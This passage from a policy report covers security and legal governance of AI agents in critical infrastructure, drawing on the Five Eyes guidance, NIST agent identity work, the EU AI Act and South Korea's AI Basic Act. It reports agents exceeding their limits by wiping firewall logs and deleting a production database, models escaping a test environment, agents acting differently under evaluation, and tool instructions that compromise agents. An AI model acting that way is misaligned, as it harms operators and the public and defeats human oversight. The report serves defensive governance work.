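Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. In the guide's scenario, a group of agents plans tasks, retrieves information and carries out the work. A small coordination flaw makes them repeatedly replan and hand over vague subtasks, until the extra traffic strains the system. Some agents produce false output, which others accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious or badly configured tool, whose instructions compromise another agent and expose sensitive data. An operator who tested each agent separately could easily have missed this,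 because no single fault explains the outcome.

In the guidance's accountability example, several agents share the work of approving a payment or updating a record, and the result is wrong. Each agent made only part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, so the organisation can't tell which component or design choice caused the error. It therefore struggles to explain the result, assign responsibility or show that it followed the rules.

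### Identity and permissions

ASD's ACSC recommends that every agent have its own identity, backed by cryptographic keys or certificates that let other systems verify which agent is calling. The operator keeps a register of trusted agents, regularly compares it with the agents running, and denies access to any agent or key that isn't on it. An agent must prove its identity again for each sensitive call. It should also prove that it is running the expected, unmodified code.

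These measures work well against an impostor with a stolen password but less well against planted text that misleads a genuine agent, because that agent's keys are still valid and its code is unchanged. The operator therefore also has to limit what a genuine agent may do.

The agencies apply least privilege to time as well as scope. An agent receives extra rights for a particular subtask and loses them when the subtask ends. It may not change its own privileges, and it may not pass authority to another agent without approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. The guide also suggests separate agent roles, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", to keep reading apart from execution.

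### Approval, and who decides when it is necessary

The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action before an agent takes it. Their examples are system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. A request to delete logs should go into quarantine until a person reviews it, which would have stopped the patching agent from wiping the firewall logs.

The guide leaves the choice of which actions need approval to designers or operators, never to the agent. If an agent could classify its own actions, an attacker who misled it could also convince it that an action needed no approval. The guide doesn't specify who decides if the designer and operator disagree. A software supplier knows how its agent works, but only the grid operator knows that a particular breaker feeds a hospital, so the operator should at least be able to add actions to the supplier's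 list.

For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest that several agents approve jointly. High-stakes actions also require a person's approval. Agents that use the same model or read the same forged invoice can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear. The agencies also warn that a compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms. An operator who relies on this control should make sure the agents check different sources.

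### Logs, monitoring and recovery

The guide recommends that operators log each agent's tool calls in human-readable form, along with its exchanges with other agents, the information it retrieves and any change to its privileges. A unified log of the exchanges between agents would help in the accountability example, where each agent's record covered only part of the decision. The agencies also recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare an agent's own reports with the system's logs. This fits the evidence described earlier that records kept outside an agent's software capture events that its own log omits.

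During a task, monitors should compare the agent's current goal with the approved one and flag unusual behaviour. People should be able to interrupt the work. The agencies acknowledge that speed is a problem and that some of an agent's tools may operate outside the area the operator monitors.

For recovery, the guidance recommends saving versions of an agent so that the operator can return to one that behaved well. Doing so stops further errors but does not recover money the agent has already paid out. The guidance also calls for actions to be reversible where a person may need to correct them. A company could meet this recommendation by holding payments to new suppliers for a day before releasing them.

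The agencies recommend that, by default, an agent stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain. They also want systems to keep some functions running when others fail. Stopping is a sensible default for purchasing, where most orders can wait. It is less reliable for physical equipment, for the reasons given earlier. For governance in that setting, the agencies refer readers to CISA's December 2025 guidance on operational technology.

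### Low-risk tasks first

The guide's introduction advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but its conclusion advises them to begin with such tasks. The introduction's wording would keep agents away from payments and switching commands indefinitely, while the conclusion's allows for expansion.

Most of the guide supports the second reading. It recommends deploying agents in phases and gradually giving them more access and autonomy, and its rules for approving high-stakes actions would be largely unnecessary if agents never took such actions. But the agencies' publicity has not been entirely consistent. In its launch notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent body of ASD's ACSC, told organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* took the message as advice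 to use agents only where strictly necessary.

The agencies ask organisations to consider whether they need an agent, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it. They advise operators to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. For the procurement company, this would mean slower purchases, more signatures and a smaller saving in staff time.

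The agencies' own examples show why operators should be careful about calling an agent "low-risk". The attacker entered the procurement system through a low-risk tool, and installing patches is routine work. In both cases the danger came from what the agent had access to. An operator should therefore judge an agent by the worst action its permissions allow, even if its usual task is harmless.

### The cost of caution

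An operator can reasonably object that agents are often least useful for low-risk tasks. Summarising a maintenance meeting saves an engineer half an hour, whereas finding the best way to restore power after a storm could benefit thousands of households. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* supports part of this argument, describing agents' real-world usefulness as constrained by their ability to interact with external systems and internal data. NIST was arguing for common standards, but the same reasoning implies that an agent cut off from important systems will achieve less.

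Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, wrote in a blog post republished by New Business that it understands the desire for these benefits and encourages responsible adoption that can grow. In its summary on Mondaq, the law firm is more sympathetic to operators and suggests weighing the recommendations against business priorities, the pace of innovation and a company's tolerance for risk.

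The agencies say that nobody can yet test agents well enough. According to ASD's ACSC, the results of existing evaluations can shift with small changes in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions. The agencies say these gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible". An agent may also behave differently during evaluation. Six months of tests without a failure would therefore give a grid operator limited assurance about how an agent would perform in its first severe storm.

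This is a strong argument against giving agents control over irreversible actions. ITPro mentions an agent that wiped the production database of PocketOS, a startup, in nine seconds, too fast for most supervisors to notice, let alone intervene. The argument is weaker for easily reversible actions, because an operator can learn from mistakes while the damage stays tolerable.

The Five Eyes agencies tell operators to use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's autonomy, yet they consider evaluation immature. They don't say what test result, period of safe operation or other sign would justify moving to the next stage. A company could therefore stay at the first stage for years or expand after a weak test, and in either case claim to have followed the advice.

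Operators can avoid some of this difficulty by testing the limits around an agent, such as a payment cap, which is easier than predicting everything the agent might propose. They can also keep much of the benefit by letting the agent propose actions and having a person carry them out. For example, an agent's plan for restoring power after a storm is useful even if a dispatcher sends every command, although this takes longer. When seconds matter, grid operators will usually do better to rely on conventional automatic protection, which engineers can test more completely.

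### What the guide leaves to operators

The guide is voluntary. According to its disclaimer, the contents are general and should not be treated as legal advice, and the agencies attach no deadline or penalty to any recommendation. The NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency and a co-author, encourages organisations to adopt the measures. CISA tells readers to "read and implement the guidance", but this doesn't create a legal duty.

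The agencies set no numerical thresholds. They require approval for high-impact actions but don't specify what amount of money, number of customers or change in power output counts as high impact. Temporary permissions must expire, but the guide doesn't specify how soon. It sets no minimum period for keeping logs and no maximum number of requests that one approver should handle per hour.

The agencies say unusual behaviour should trigger an alert or a pause, but they don't specify who receives the alert, how fast that person must respond or when the operator should tell a public authority.

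The guide also offers little sector-specific advice. The agencies wrote it partly for critical infrastructure, but their main scenarios involve purchasing, customer support, software patches, cooperating software agents, and payments or records. None is set in a power station, a telephone network or a railway control centre. The New Zealand edition's summary of the guide by ASD's ACSC likewise describes its subject as agents in IT environments.

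These gaps have defensible reasons. A payment that would ruin a small water company might be trivial for a national bank, and any limit that suited both would probably be useless. The agencies offer a method that each sector could adapt, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, for finding harm that comes from interactions among people, software and equipment. A railway could use it to work out what would happen if an agent sent a correct signal command a minute too late. Operators would still have to set their own limits, which will be hardest for those with the least expertise.

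### The agencies' later statements

In the months after publication, the agencies mostly repeated and sharpened the advice. DIGIT quoted a warning from the NCSC's summary that an agent is not ready if an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain the agent's actions. This is a simpler test than the guide's long lists, although a company still has to decide how much understanding is enough. In July the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published the guidance as a web page, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026).

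On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued a joint warning about the most advanced AI models. They said that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). They were mainly concerned with attackers who use AI, but the warning is also relevant to operators who run agents. A company that reviews its agents' permissions once a year may be relying on an old estimate of what an attacker can do with them.

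The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) returned to the subject on 24 July, after OpenAI models left their test environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. It noted that OpenAI had deliberately disabled some safeguards for the test, so the conditions differed from normal use. It still repeated the advice to start with lower-risk uses, and said that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance measures mature. It did not explain how to measure the necessary assurance. The directorate also encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI for cyber defence.

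The NCSC published interim practical advice on 20 August, after several incidents of unintended activity by AI models. It recommended that organisations first work out how much autonomy a system needs, then use sandboxes and tightly controlled access to limit the damage it can do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* adds that organisations should keep an emergency shutdown capability and be able to attribute actions to a particular system or user. The NCSC is still developing formal guidance to replace this advice.

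### NIST's work on agent identity and standards

NIST is working on a narrower part of the problem, which is how a computer system can tell which agent is calling, whom it acts for and what it may do. On 17 February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST also planned listening sessions from April on what prevents particular sectors from adopting AI.

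The law firm Pillsbury advised institutions to take part early, because the resulting standards might later influence procurement requirements and supervisors' decisions.

The technical plan, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), appeared the same month and proposed applying existing identity standards to agents. One of these standards, OAuth, uses digital passes called tokens, which a service checks before it grants a request. If an engineer asks an agent to order a spare part, the company could issue a token that names both the engineer and the agent, covers one supplier and one amount, and expires within an hour. The purchasing system would check the token before accepting the order, and the log would record whose authority the agent used.

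Anyone who steals such a token may be able to use it until it expires. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

The concept paper also asks the public questions that the Five Eyes guide does not address. One is how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. The guide tells operators to grant the minimum access that a task requires, but a procurement agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs a new supplier's catalogue. An agent with too few permissions will fail or keep asking for more, while granting enough for every possibility recreates the situation in the guide's privilege example. Booth and colleagues also ask how to link an agent's identity to that of the person who approves its actions, and how to make its logs tamper-proof.

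The project's initial scope excludes outside agents from untrusted sources. Its proposed uses are office work, security and software development, so it has no example from a control room. A grid operator could use the work to manage its own office agents, but would get less help with an unfamiliar contractor's agent.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference notice, reports that more than 600 responses arrived. NIST then began a series of posts with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), on why agents need a strong identity foundation. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles for such systems.

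Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should become involved as the stakes rise, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST's position is that "guardrails alone are insufficient". (The agency now uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, as a September executive order requires of federal agencies.)

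According to Biometric Update, stopping a confused deputy takes four of these measures together. The procurement agent shows what each could contribute:

- Delegation ties each request to the person who made it, so a clerk cannot use the agent to approve a payment that the clerk has no right to approve.
- Least privilege limits the agent to the suppliers and amounts that the current order requires.
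- Policy separation keeps the payment rules outside the agent, where a misleading message to the agent cannot change them.
- Deterministic access decisions apply fixed rules, so the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer.

These measures would have made the attack in the guide's example much harder. They would not detect the forged invoice or the overloaded power line described earlier, because detecting them requires information about the invoice or the grid as well as about the agent.

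NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every principle. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence plans to run demonstrations in business and consumer settings and then publish a practice guide with detailed instructions.

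## The European Union's law on AI in critical infrastructure

The EU's AI Act of 2024 legally requires some of the safeguards that the Five Eyes agencies recommend. Its rules on human oversight, logs and serious incidents apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as "high-risk", so an operator first has to work out whether an agent is in that class.

A system can enter the class in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts and trains. Article 6(2) covers AI for the purposes listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that annex includes AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. South Korea's AI law has a similar category.

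Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. The deployer, such as a grid operator, uses the system and has fewer duties. An operator can become a provider without intending to. If it buys a general office agent and connects it to circuit breakers, the new purpose may make the system high-risk and the operator its provider.

The original supplier must then normally share technical documents and information about known failures. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, spelled out this duty when it amended the Act in July 2026. But the supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. An operator should therefore check the licence before connecting the agent.

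### Which operators the category covers

In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. According to the draft, the list in Annex III is exhaustive. Railways, banks and oil pipelines are therefore outside point 2, however critical they may be.

The Commission also reads point 2 as covering only "critical entities", organisations that a national government has identified under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022. The same pump-control system could therefore be high-risk at a large city's waterworks but not at a small town's.

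A supplier may not know which of its customers are critical entities, because a customer does not have to disclose its status. The Commission replies that a supplier can build every copy to the high-risk standard, or a customer can demand compliance in the contract without giving the reason. The contract option depends on the customer knowing to ask for compliance.

A court may reject the Commission's reading. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the directive. That definition covers assets necessary for an essential service and does not require a government to have identified their owner. According to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission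 planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### What counts as a safety component

Under the amended Act, a component qualifies if it has a safety function, meaning it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction may endanger them. The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

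The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but do not create duties, are narrower. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, on ai-act-law.eu, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

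The same recital excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's example is an AI honeypot, a decoy that attracts attackers so that defenders can study or stop them. Protection against intruders falls mainly under separate cybersecurity law, although an intruder who opens a breaker can do as much harm as a faulty agent.

Recital 55 fits agents badly. Suppose an agent runs a power grid at the lowest possible cost. It would not be a safety component under the recital, because it has no protective purpose and the grid depends on it. But its failure could black out a city, so it would be one under the amended articles. The articles should prevail because they are the binding text. They also give the more sensible result, since otherwise the emergency cut-off would be high-risk but the agent it guards against would not.

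The Commission wrote its draft before the Omnibus became law and focused on whether a system performs a protective function. It also told providers to consider whether an independent backup could prevent the harm. A grid operator therefore has a legal as well as an engineering reason to keep conventional protection that works without the agent.

### A grid-control agent

An agent that disconnects an overloaded line to prevent a fire is probably a safety component however the law is read, if a critical entity uses it. Systems that only advise the control room are harder to classify. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website lists two electricity examples that are safety components and seven that are not.

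One of the two is a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as distributing load or shutting down. One of the seven also detects anomalies in grid data, but for a human operator to check. The Service Desk explains that this second system only informs the operator's decision and has no direct safety function. Two engineers could easily disagree about which description fits their software.

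Another excluded system predicts outages and warns the control centre, which can then switch loads to prevent them. The Service Desk reasons that the warning is one precaution among several and that a false alarm would not itself cause an outage. But a missed warning could matter a great deal if operators relied on the system and had stopped looking for signs of an outage themselves.

These examples are also hard to reconcile with the draft's general rule on human involvement. The European Commission says that a person's involvement does not change a system's purpose, and that a provider cannot remove a system from the high-risk class just by requiring human approval. But Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. The provider must document why the exemption applies and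 register the system.

The Commission assesses several agents together whenever their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, so dividing the work among them does not avoid high-risk classification either. For example, one agent might read measurements, a second might plan and a third might send commands.

### A network-repair agent

Public telephone and data networks count as critical digital infrastructure, along with cloud services, data centres and internet exchange points. But an agent that repairs them will often fall outside point 2. The Commission's examples of systems without a direct safety function include AI that manages fault tickets, optimises a network or predicts its load. Its only example of a digital infrastructure system that falls under point 2 is the fire alarm control mentioned in Recital 55.

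The distinction depends on physical harm. A repair agent that misroutes traffic and cuts off a million people's internet connection causes a serious loss of service, but not necessarily an injury. If the same error cuts off emergency calls, people may die, and the Omnibus's rule on dangerous failures could then bring the agent into the class. The Commission's telecoms examples do not consider this case.

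The operator has duties under NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity in important sectors, which covers the organisation's networks and systems whether or not they use AI. The directive requires measures such as access control, supplier security and plans for keeping services running, and makes senior managers responsible for approving them. For an AI agent that repairs networks, this would mean controlling the agent's credentials and being able to restore the previous configuration. NIS2 does not specify which repairs the agent may make on its own.

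### A trading agent

Annex III does not list agents that trade shares or electricity. Point 5 covers some financial uses, including AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness or prices life and health insurance. The mortgage decision discussed under China's policy would therefore normally be high-risk in the EU. An agent that freezes a suspicious card payment would not be high-risk, because the Act exempts fraud detection from the credit category.

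A system that can affect the power supply does not automatically fall into the class. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk describes a system that forecasts grid imbalances at intervals such as 15 minutes and directly influences market players. The Service Desk accepts that a malfunction could lead to poor dispatch decisions and affect grid stability, but places the system outside the class because it sees no direct link to the potential harm.

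In finance, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) fills part of the gap. It has applied to banks, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025, and it covers the computer systems behind a trading agent. A firm must manage and test these systems, report major incidents, and plan how it would leave an outside supplier that supports a critical function. If a bank's agent depends on one company's language model, the bank needs a workable plan for when that company withdraws it.

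DORA deals mainly with technology failures. An agent that crashes or leaks customer data clearly causes a technology incident, but one that works as designed and makes a series of bad trades may not. Limits on its trading therefore have to come from other rules, including the EU's older ones on algorithmic trading.

### A rail-signalling system

Point 2 does not list rail, but the European Commission notes that AI in rail systems may be high-risk under the product route in Article 6(1). According to the Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, the AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and that product must need an independent conformity assessment. An AI system that helps decide whether a train may enter a section of track would plausibly meet both conditions.

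The high-risk label has much less effect on rail than on a power grid. The rail interoperability law is in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, and only the Act's classification rule, its provisions on real-world testing and a group of final articles apply to products in that section. The duties on oversight, logs and incidents do not apply directly.

Instead, the Commission must take the Act's design requirements into account when it writes new rail rules. These requirements include human oversight and the ability to keep logs, but not the deployer's duties or the reporting of serious incidents. For machinery, which the Omnibus moved into the same section, the Commission must adopt rules that also reflect the Act's provisions on log retention and incident reports. The Omnibus contains no similar instruction for rail, where such duties depend on railway safety law and NIS2.

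### Human oversight and logs

If a grid agent is high-risk under point 2, Article 14 requires the provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". The oversight measures must suit the agent's risks, autonomy and setting.

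Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A night-shift technician who may watch the agent but needs a manager's permission to stop it would not meet this standard. Sharma and Pursiainen note that oversight under the Act can also include operating limits that the system cannot override.

Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. The provider (Article 19) and the deployer (Article 26) must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. China's Cybersecurity Law sets the same minimum for network logs.

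Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough to trace slow faults. If an agent stores a false capacity limit in January and overloads a line in September, the log entry that explains the error may have been deleted. An operator could reasonably conclude that several years is a suitable period for keeping a grid agent's logs. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but this describes the system's design, not what it did on a particular day.

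Article 12 does not give a detailed list of what an infrastructure log must contain. It does give such a list for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must identify the people who checked the result. A grid operator could record every command without recording who approved it. The article also does not expressly require tamper-evident logs.

People who depend on infrastructure have fewer protections than people affected by other high-risk systems. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a system, and Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions. Both articles exclude the critical infrastructure systems listed in point 2 of Annex III. A household that loses power because of an agent's decision would have to rely on energy or consumer law to get an explanation.

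### Reports of serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to a national authority. A deployer that discovers such an incident must immediately inform the provider and the authorities. Reports about critical infrastructure go to national authorities even when one company made both the agent and its underlying model, because the European Union excluded point 2 from the cases it assigned to its central AI Office.

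The table compares the AI Act's reporting deadlines with those in NIS2 and DORA. The AI Act's deadlines are outer limits, because the provider must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm.

| Law | Event | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days of awareness | As the investigation requires |
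| AI Act | Death of a person | Within 10 days of awareness | As the investigation requires |
| AI Act | Other serious incidents, such as serious damage to health or property | Within 15 days of awareness | As the investigation requires |
| NIS2 | Significant incident | Within 24 hours of awareness | Fuller notice within 72 hours of awareness; final report a month after that notice |
| DORA | Major technology incident | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and 24 hours of awareness | Update within 72 hours of the first report; final report a month after the update |

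The two-day limit applies only if the disruption is both serious and irreversible. Suppose an agent blacks out a region and operators restore power after five hours. The company could argue that the disruption was reversible, in which case the AI Act would require a report only if the blackout also caused another listed harm, such as a death or serious damage to property.

NIS2 would probably cover the same event, because its test includes incidents that are merely capable of causing severe disruption, and this makes it the more useful law for early warning. But a NIS2 report does not have to include what the agent decided or why, and it may go to an authority that does not supervise AI. None of the three laws sets a threshold at which an agent must alert the shift operator before harm occurs.

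### The delay to December 2027

The duties for systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The European Union said it postponed the duties because technical standards were late and national supervision was unfinished.

This argument has some merit. A provider can't easily show that its oversight measures meet the law if the standard for testing them doesn't exist, and a rushed assessment might have produced paperwork without improving safety much. But the delay also gives companies 16 more months in which they can put agents into control rooms without these duties. The delay doesn't apply to Article 73, but that article covers only high-risk systems, so it has little practical effect on infrastructure until the classification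 rules apply.

The Act covers a system already on the market or in use before the December date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the Omnibus, a supplier that has lawfully sold one copy of a dispatch agent by then can keep selling unchanged copies of the same model without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

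Suppliers of agents may find it hard to keep this exemption because they often add tools or replace the language model, and a new model that plans differently seems to be a significant change. An operator buying an agent in 2027 should ask which planned updates would end the exemption and who would then pay for the assessment. NIS2 and DORA still apply during the delay.

### Do overseers catch errors?

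Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Experiments suggest that awareness alone is unlikely to prevent it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate instruments contradicted it.

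The exact figures come from students in a laboratory and should not be applied to control-room engineers on a power grid. But the problem also affects trained professionals. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 studies, many from healthcare. When they pooled results on software that advises clinicians, they found that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26% compared with no advice. Correct advice also prevents errors, so this does not mean that people generally do better without such software.

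A small error rate can matter when an agent makes many proposals. Suppose a grid agent makes 200 proposals a day, 1% are wrong, and the overseer misses 41% of the wrong ones, as the students with the flight aid did. The expected number of errors that get through is 200 × 0.01 × 0.41 = 0.82 a day, or about 300 a year. A real operator would need its own figures, and many of the errors might be harmless. Still, having an approver is weak evidence of safety unless someone has measured how many errors the approver catches.

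Defenders of human oversight can reply that operators can design and test it like any other safeguard. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did so in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), with 24 people in a simulated process-control task where an automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Participants who had seen the aid fail occasionally during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, but still incompletely. The experiment was small, but its task was much closer to infrastructure work than the flight simulation was.

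A grid operator could apply the same idea by inserting known errors into training exercises and recording how many the staff reject. If staff miss too many, the operator can reduce the number of proposals, show the underlying measurements beside each one, or require a second check for the most dangerous commands. The exercises should include storms and equipment failures because stress and information overload impair human judgement in a crisis, as Sharma and Pursiainen point out. They recommend substantial investment in simulation-based training.

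The reply is persuasive when there is time to check a decision, but weaker when an agent acts within seconds. Article 14 covers both cases by requiring oversight that suits the risk, but it does not set a minimum share of errors that oversight must catch or require the operator to measure that share.

### No reserved decisions for infrastructure

The Act does not list any infrastructure decision that only a person may take. Its clearest requirement for human approval concerns remote biometric identification, where Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no equivalent requirement for shutting down a substation or closing a gas pipeline, so an AI agent may take these actions alone if its design provides effective oversight in another way.

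The lack of a list has some advantages. A law that reserved every disconnection for a person would rule out fast automatic protection and make the grid more dangerous. The right division of decisions between people and agents also varies between networks and may change as agents improve. Sharma and Pursiainen suggest that people should set the goals, limits and escalation thresholds in major crises, even where an agent handles routine operation.

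The Act gives much of the design work to the provider, although the operator knows better which commands are dangerous on its own network. Article 26 mainly requires the operator to follow the provider's instructions and appoint suitable overseers. It does not explicitly require the operator to draw up a list of commands that the agent may never send alone.

Technical standards or sector rules could list which actions an AI agent may take alone and which need a person's approval, much as aviation already distinguishes levels of automation. A useful rule for electricity might let an agent disconnect a line automatically to prevent immediate damage, but require a named person to approve any planned disconnection of a hospital. Until a regulator writes such a rule, operators have to decide for themselves which actions need approval.

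## South Korea and the United States: legal duty and voluntary guidance

South Korea has a single binding AI law for all sectors, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary guidance for AI in infrastructure, alongside older binding rules for sectors such as electricity, banking and aviation. Montana has a state law on AI-controlled infrastructure, but before passing it, legislators removed a requirement that operators be able to switch the AI off.

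### Which Korean uses are high-impact

The Korean Act's main safety duties apply to "high-impact" AI. *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, describes a two-step test. The system must operate in a field listed in Article 2, and it must be likely to significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights, or to put them at risk.

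The listed fields include energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities, according to a translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In transport, the list covers the main operation and management of vehicles, facilities and transport systems. Unlike the EU's high-risk list, it isn't confined to roads. It also includes judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as loan assessments.

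Telecom networks and financial trading are not on the list. The government can add fields by decree, but neither is among the ten fields in the Ministry of Science and ICT's guideline on the duties of high-impact AI operators. The list arguably covers an agent that trades electricity, since trading could count as part of energy supply, but it seems clearly to exclude one that trades shares.

"Energy supply" is also much wider than the EU's category, which covers only safety components. A Korean power company's demand forecasts fall within a listed field even though they do not directly protect anyone, so whether the system is high-impact depends on the second step. According to Bae, Kim & Lee, that step involves weighing the rights at stake and how far the AI raises the risk, but also the system's benefits and social acceptability. Two companies could weigh these factors differently and reach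 opposite conclusions about similar software.

Companies classify their own systems before offering them and may ask the ministry to confirm the result. *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea* (2026) advises them to record each classification decision, including who could be affected and how severe, likely and reversible the possible harm is. The ministry adopted revised classification guidelines on 29 January 2026, a week after the previous version, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026).

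*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the American technology think tank ITIF, criticises the Act's broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers". It proposes narrowing the term "AI system" to systems that create novel governance challenges. This would spare companies some paperwork for familiar software, but novelty is a poor guide to danger in a control room, where an old forecasting model can still cause a blackout if dispatchers rely on it.

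### Who has to comply

The duties fall on "AI business operators", meaning companies that develop AI and companies that use someone else's AI to offer AI products or services. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), another law firm's newsletter, notes that the Act does not regulate "users", meaning those who receive such products or services.

This distinction leaves a gap for infrastructure. A grid company that buys a dispatch agent for its own control room sells electricity, which is not obviously an AI service, so it could argue that it is only a user and that the supplier alone has duties. In its guideline, the ministry tells businesses that merely run a purchased system to plan for its operating risks. But this advice is for businesses that already count as AI operators, so it doesn't clearly settle the grid company's position. The company has good reason to ask the ministry, because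 its own staff would have to stop the agent.

### Supervision, risk management and records

Article 34 requires providers of high-impact AI to do five main things:

- run a risk management plan
- explain the system's results, its main criteria and its training data, as far as this is technically possible
- protect users
- have people manage and supervise the system
- prepare and keep documents that show what they did

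Under Article 27 of the enforcement decree, a company must post the main points of its plans at its premises or on its website. It must also post the name and contact details of the person who supervises the AI. It may leave out trade secrets.

The decree treats a company that uses another developer's system as having taken the first three measures if the developer has already taken them and the company makes no major change to the system's function. This does not apply to human supervision or documents, so a company that offers a service built on a purchased agent must provide its own supervisor. It may ask the developer for the information it needs, but the developer only has to try to cooperate.

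Under the ministry's guideline, supervision does not require anyone to watch the system around the clock. A company can choose constant intervention or intervention only in exceptional cases, depending on the risk, and existing staff can do the job. In the ministry's view, the important thing is that the company has clearly defined the authority and criteria for stepping in immediately when something goes wrong.

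This is the closest the Korean rules come to a decision authority boundary. Article 34 and the decree list no action that needs a person's prior approval or that only a person may take. The published name could also mislead. For example, a power company might name its head of digital operations when only the shift engineer is there to stop the agent at night. A company that followed the ministry's guideline would avoid this, but the guideline is not binding.

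The company must keep its documents for five years. These show that it took the required measures, such as writing a risk plan and appointing a supervisor. The EU's six-month minimum applies to logs, whereas Article 34 of the Korean law does not expressly require a log of each command and approval. An investigator could therefore find a complete file in South Korea and still be unable to tell who allowed an agent to disconnect a line.

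Two further provisions soften the duties. The minister may publish detailed requirements, but can only recommend that companies follow them. A company also counts as having complied if it has taken equivalent measures under certain other laws. This exemption is sensible for a nuclear plant with an established safety regime, provided that those measures deal with the AI's errors.

### Orders, fines and the grace period

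If a company provides a high-impact dispatch agent without appointing a supervisor, the ministry must first investigate and issue a corrective order. It can fine the company only if the company ignores that order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. But the ministry can fine a company without a prior order for failing to tell users in advance that its product relies on high-impact AI.

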